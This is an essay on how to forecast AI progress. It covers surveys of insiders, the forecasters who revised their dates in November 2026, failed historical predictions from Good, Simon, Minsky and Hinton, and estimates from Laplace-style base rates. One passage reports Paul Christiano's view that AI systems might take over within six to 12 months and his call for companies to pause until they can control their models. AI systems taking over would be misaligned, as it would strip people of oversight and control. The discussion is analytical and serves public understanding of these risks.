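AI company staff expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys for Anthropic in which 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff use models that outsiders haven't seen, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job there.

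Surveys can't separate these explanations, but past predictions help somewhat. If company insiders simply exaggerated, their predicted dates would consistently be too early. Musk's were, but the date OpenAI forecast for larger discoveries was about two years too late. The outside panels have mostly been too cautious. This suggests that outsiders should give some weight to what insiders expect, especially over the next year or two. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies to keep more of their most capable research systems to themselves, which would leave outsiders with even less evidence.

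Independent evaluators and critics have interests too. A prominent sceptic who concedes too much can lose standing, just as an executive who does so can lose investors. METR depends on AI companies for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author of METR's Anthropic assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw.

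#### Slow to update

Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have changed their minds slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39 levels.

Astral Codex Ten offers two explanations for why good forecasters keep underestimating AI. The first is that progress in different areas of AI is correlated, so many failed forecasts may reflect one mistake, and forecasters could just as easily overestimate progress in the next few years. The second is that their usual method may not suit AI. Superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened and make small adjustments. Mayland, for example, started from the fact that mathematicians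 had solved one of the seven Millennium problems, most of which were around a century old. This method works well in politics, but in AI, people who trusted a general theory, such as that scaling would keep working, have often done better.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on a set of 2025 predictions as people who expected it later. Accuracy over one year doesn't settle who is right about the longer term, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy.

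#### The November revisions

In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, several prominent forecasters moved their dates much earlier, including the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, Christiano said that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months, according to thezvi. He wants companies to pause until they can control their models much better. Mother Jones describes such short timelines as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, so his view is not independent of METR's.

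Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious about 2027, although he thinks it is clearly a mistake to rule out superintelligence that year. He argues that many of these forecasters were making updates they should have made earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing faster research for months and METR's report should not have surprised them so much. He also warns that when growth is exponential, a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the forecast date a long way.

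Some forecasters may now have brought their dates forward too far. On 18 November, OpenAI published research on how much AI was speeding up its work. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one METR had used for Anthropic. If the results differ because METR's estimate is too high, forecasters who relied on it should move their dates part of the way back.

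## Earlier predictions that failed, and how much they should count

In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away, with a range of 13 to 30. He expected that once a machine could design a better one, people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines. In 1962 he put the date at 1978, and in 1970 at around 1994, give or take ten years. All of those dates have passed. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down these and other guesses and read them in context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Failures like Good's are a reason to be wary of anyone who expects AI to replace researchers by 2028, but how strong a reason depends on whether today's forecasters are making the same mistake.

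### Ten-year forecasts from 1957

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech he had written with Allen Newell, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would "discover and prove" an important new theorem, and would write music that critics took seriously. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

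Simon and Newell had some evidence for their predictions. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their examples, which include one computer that designed small electric motors, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and a third that composed music. Each program did a small or easy version of the task, and they expected the hard version to follow soon. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) quotes a letter to the journal that published their predictions, in which the mathematician Richard Bellman mocked them. He advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in his own time to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions.

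The chess prediction took 40 years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction is harder to date. A program solved the Robbins problem, an open question in algebra, in 1996, but people had posed it. In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* (2002), Colton could find no theorem that mathematicians considered important and that a computer had both discovered and proved. Even the Riemann proof of 2026 does not meet that standard.

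Simon told Colton that researchers had largely given up heuristics, or rules of thumb for picking promising steps. They had turned to methods that are guaranteed to find a proof eventually but have to search far too many possibilities. With 30 options at each step, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences of ten steps, a growth known as the combinatorial explosion. Colton thinks the main reason may have been the assumption that the computer would work autonomously. Researchers had put much more effort into programs that prove theorems than into programs that suggest them. Similarly, AI systems in 2026 are far better at solving problems than at choosing them.

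Simon later wrote to a professor that his predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again. That is generous to himself, but he was right that computers would eventually master chess. It took four times as long as he predicted. If a forecast of AI researchers in two years is off by the same factor, they will arrive in eight.

### Was the early optimism typical?

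Simon also predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. People often cite his 1965 book for this, but Muehlhauser traces the prediction to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and some face-to-face jobs. His technical claim was badly wrong, but he did not predict that machines would replace everyone.

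Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but it was not. His most famous forecast is less reliable evidence because he vehemently denied making it. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The article also contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was nearly ready to explore the moon.

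Some of the optimism was deliberate. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) recalled wanting the predictions he made at IBM to be as advanced as possible, partly to make people notice computers.

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable at all. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". The first known survey, in 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Most therefore rejected the founders' timetable, but more than half expected human-level intelligence by 2022, so the typical expert was also too optimistic.

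In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for a British research council. He concluded that it had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion in particular. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

Excitement returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The project produced machines designed for fast logical inference, but ordinary computers caught up with them, and nothing like general intelligence followed. Muehlhauser thinks the hype of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products. If so, the Fifth Generation's failure is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, and leading researchers have widely expected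 human-level AI soon in only one earlier period.

### Early discovery programs

Some early programs did some scientific work. DENDRAL, a Stanford project that began in the 1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data, mainly the masses of their fragments. King says it performed at an expert level in its speciality. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, used examples to learn rules for interpreting such data.

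BACON, which Simon helped to develop, looked for equations that fit tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other. If one rose as the other fell, it tried multiplying them. It stopped when it found a combination that stayed constant. Given each planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and the length of its year, *P*, it could go from *D*/*P* to *D*²/*P* and then to *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, and its year is 11.86 times as long, so its value is 5.2³/11.86², or 1.0, the same as the Earth's.

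BACON's makers gave it the right columns of numbers, whereas Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare without knowing that a simple law existed. King thinks the program mattered more for showing that a computer could do part of the work of discovery by searching than for the laws it rediscovered.

AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, came closer to choosing its own questions. It started with simple ideas about sets and used about 250 rules of thumb to form new concepts and judge which were interesting. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but mathematicians already knew about both. It later stopped producing good ideas. Lenat concluded that AM had worked partly because small changes to code in Lisp, its programming language, often happened to produce meaningful mathematics.

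King says that AM and its successor, EURISKO, addressed the still unsolved problem of how a machine can invent concepts its designers did not specify. Even his own robot, Adam, worked on a question about yeast that people had chosen.

### The materials claims of 2023

In November 2023, *Nature* published two papers that seemed to show AI transforming an experimental science. Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were likely to be stable. A team at Berkeley reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted over 17 days.

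Other chemists soon objected. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's crystals and found little evidence of any that were new, credible and useful. A group that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reviewed A-Lab's results and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They argued that the predictions assumed each element occupies its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in many real compounds different elements share positions at random. A-Lab had apparently made some of these known, disordered compounds, and its software had misidentified them as the new, ordered ones. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

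Despite the dispute, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Sakana's AI Scientist, still cites both results as examples of AI discovering new materials. A-Lab did choose recipes, run experiments and learn from failures, which is real progress in automation. But identifying the product was part of the research, and the system was unreliable at it. Like OpenAI's withdrawn Erdős claim of 2025, the episode is a reason to wait for outside specialists to check an announcement before counting it as a discovery.

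### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

Hinton was right that AI would get good at reading scans. But early systems typically looked for only one or a few conditions, and often did worse on images from hospitals that were not in their training data. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton later said he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

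Forecasts of when AI will match scientists could fail in the same way. A system might beat researchers at every part of the job that tests cover and still be unable to do the job.

### Predictions that machines would fail

Sceptics have a poor record too. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have any. The same year, the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes human-level AI impossible. The theorem implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true statement it cannot prove, and Lucas thought people could see that such statements were true but machines could not. Translation programs now work well, though nobody has settled whether they have intuition. Lucas's conclusion is still open, but computers have since proved theorems that people had failed to prove.

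In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence, because people rely on a great deal of judgement that they can't write down as explicit rules. Muehlhauser considers this critique largely correct, and impressive in hindsight. But many of Dreyfus's predictions were too broad, because he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer that followed hand-written rules. Modern neural networks run on digital computers and learn patterns that nobody wrote down.

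The same thing could happen to current objections. Someone may be right that today's language models can't choose good research questions but wrong to conclude that no AI will do so soon.

### Do predicted dates follow a pattern?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, or something close enough for Armstrong to convert into one. The dates often differed by 50 years or more. The most common prediction, made in 34 of the 95 cases, was that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

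A forecast that AI is about 20 years away is convenient because it is soon enough to make the work seem important, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

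The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016) found, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that this conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study is therefore no longer evidence that expertise is worthless, but the correction doesn't show that the experts were accurate, since their dates still contradict each other.

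The sample is also less varied than it looks. Muehlhauser classified 65 forecasts from a later version of the collection and found that 46 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews. A pattern in the forecast dates may therefore reflect what a few groups believed.

In a second study, in 2014, Armstrong, Sotala and a colleague examined several famous predictions in detail. They again judged experts' timelines to be unreliable, and Muehlhauser notes that they too thought Dreyfus had been right on many points. One reason for the poor record is that forecasters of human-level AI get no feedback, so they can't learn from their mistakes. People who forecast benchmark scores or time horizons now get feedback within months. The twenty-year pattern also doesn't fit the forecasts of November 2026, many of which give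 dates only one to three years away. These forecasts could still be wrong, but they will soon be tested.

### A starting probability

The record of failure can be quantified by counting the years a demanding goal has gone unmet. For example, in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which is usually considered the start of AI research, nobody has built an AI that sets its own research questions and advances an experimental field.

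Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* trials and *s* successes, the rule gives the next trial a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no successes in 70 years, the chance for next year is 1/72. The chance of failing three more times is

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 = 71/74

so the chance of success within three years is 3/74, or about 4%.

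This estimate uses only the number of years. Including current evidence means converting the probability into odds, 3 to 71, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if arrival is near than if it isn't. If the ratio is 20, the odds become 60 to 71, or about a 46% chance of success by the end of 2029, even after 70 years of failure.

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, but nobody in 1956 should have thought an AI scientist was that likely by 1957. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, addressed this in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. He set the first-year chance at around 1 in 300 by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(*n* + 300). For the next three years this gives 3/372, or 0.8%, and a likelihood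 ratio of 20 raises it to 14%.

Davidson also questioned whether years are the right unit. If progress depends on computing power, a year in which the largest training runs grow fourfold should count for more than a year in the 1970s. He therefore tried counting increases in computing power or research effort instead. His central estimate, combining these approaches, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

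A simplified version of this method counts each doubling of the computing power used for the largest training runs as one trial. That computing power doubled about every 20 months from 1956 to 2010, or about 32 times. It has since grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds about 35 doublings. At the same rate, the next three years would bring another 6.5. Laplace's rule then gives 6.5/74.5, or about 9%, twice the figure from counting years. The table applies different likelihood ratios to each starting point.

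| What counts as a trial | Chance on first trial | Next three years, before current evidence | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 4% | 17% | 46% | 68% |
| One doubling of computing power | 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 9% | 32% | 66% | 83% |
| One year | 1 in 300 | 0.8% | 4% | 14% | 29% |
| One doubling of computing power | 1 in 300 | 2% | 8% | 26% | 47% |

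The results range from 4% to 83%, so the method can't settle the question. But it does show that although past failures alone justify a low starting estimate, they don't justify keeping it low regardless of new evidence.

### How strong is the new evidence?

The likelihood ratio is a judgement. Suppose that if an AI of this kind were less than three years away, there would be an 80% chance of seeing today's results, including proofs of famous theorems and agents that beat researchers' ideas on scored tasks. For the ratio to be 20, the chance of seeing the same results if such an AI were further off would have to be as low as 4%. Someone who thinks mathematics and scored tasks are the easiest parts of research to automate might put that chance at 40%. The ratio would then be 2, and Laplace's 4% would rise only to 8%.

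Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Four independent findings, each about twice as likely if arrival is near than if it is far off, would together multiply the odds of near arrival by about 16. But if all four result from one fact, such as AI doing well wherever a program can check the answer, they should count as little more than one finding. Forecasters make the same mistake if they raise their starting odds because computing power has grown, then raise them again because of the progress that growth produced.

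Some evidence suggests that an AI able to run a research programme is not close. If it were, current systems would probably show some skill at choosing research questions, but they have been poor at this in most tests so far. Experiments also take time, so an AI that could run a research programme in 2028 might not have advanced an experimental field by the end of 2029.

Chess is a good warning about large ratios. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field that says the first AI researchers believed a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. They would presumably have treated Deep Blue's victory as overwhelming evidence that human-level AI was near. It was hardly evidence of that at all, because a machine could master chess without the other abilities that chess masters have. Mathematics may be a better guide to research than chess was, since proving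 theorems is research. But it could still be misleading about experimental science, because a machine might master mathematics without the other abilities that experiments require.

### The choice of reference class

The starting figure depends on which past cases seem relevant. Someone could argue that the rule-based programs of the 1960s have little in common with today's systems, so the count should start in 2012, when neural networks began to dominate the field. With 14 years of failure instead of 70, Laplace's rule gives 3/18, or 17%, and a likelihood ratio of 20 raises that to 80%.

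Starting the count in 2012 is defensible, but that year looks like a natural starting point largely because of the progress that followed, which the likelihood ratio already accounts for. Researchers in 1982 could have started their count with the first expert systems and reached a similarly high figure. A long count responds more slowly to real change but is harder to manipulate through the choice of start date.

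The definition of the event matters at least as much. If any new and correct theorem were enough, the run of failures would already have ended, so the 4% applies only to a more demanding definition.

### Selective memory

The early forecasts that people remember tend to be bold ones that failed, so it is fairer to score a list of forecasts fixed in advance. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey of AI researchers and found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics. He thought they had been fairly good at judging which areas would advance fastest.

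The surveys also moved in both directions. Grace and colleagues report that, of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016, the newer forecasts were earlier for three and later for 15. Those forecasts date from 2022 and 2023, before the recent acceleration, but they are evidence that experts don't always underestimate AI. The record as a whole supports wide uncertainty better than a fixed correction in either direction.

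### What earlier forecasters lacked

The strongest reason to give the early failures less weight is that the founders had so little evidence. In 1961, Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. The founders had no measured trends in what AI could do, and their programs solved only small, tidy problems. Forecasters in 2026 have several years of measurements and can observe systems that already do some professional research.

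But the founders also believed they had good evidence. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, described the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. Modern systems are well past the simple stage in mathematics and programming, but they may still be near the first step in choosing research questions and running laboratories.

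Armstrong and Sotala argued that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning progress that comes from hard work and money, and bad at predicting insight. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close, but one came 14 years later. If AI can learn to choose research questions through more computing power and training, today's trends are a reasonable guide to when it will, and the failures of the 1960s should count for little. If it needs an idea nobody has had yet, the trends are little help in predicting the date, and the long record of failure deserves more weight.
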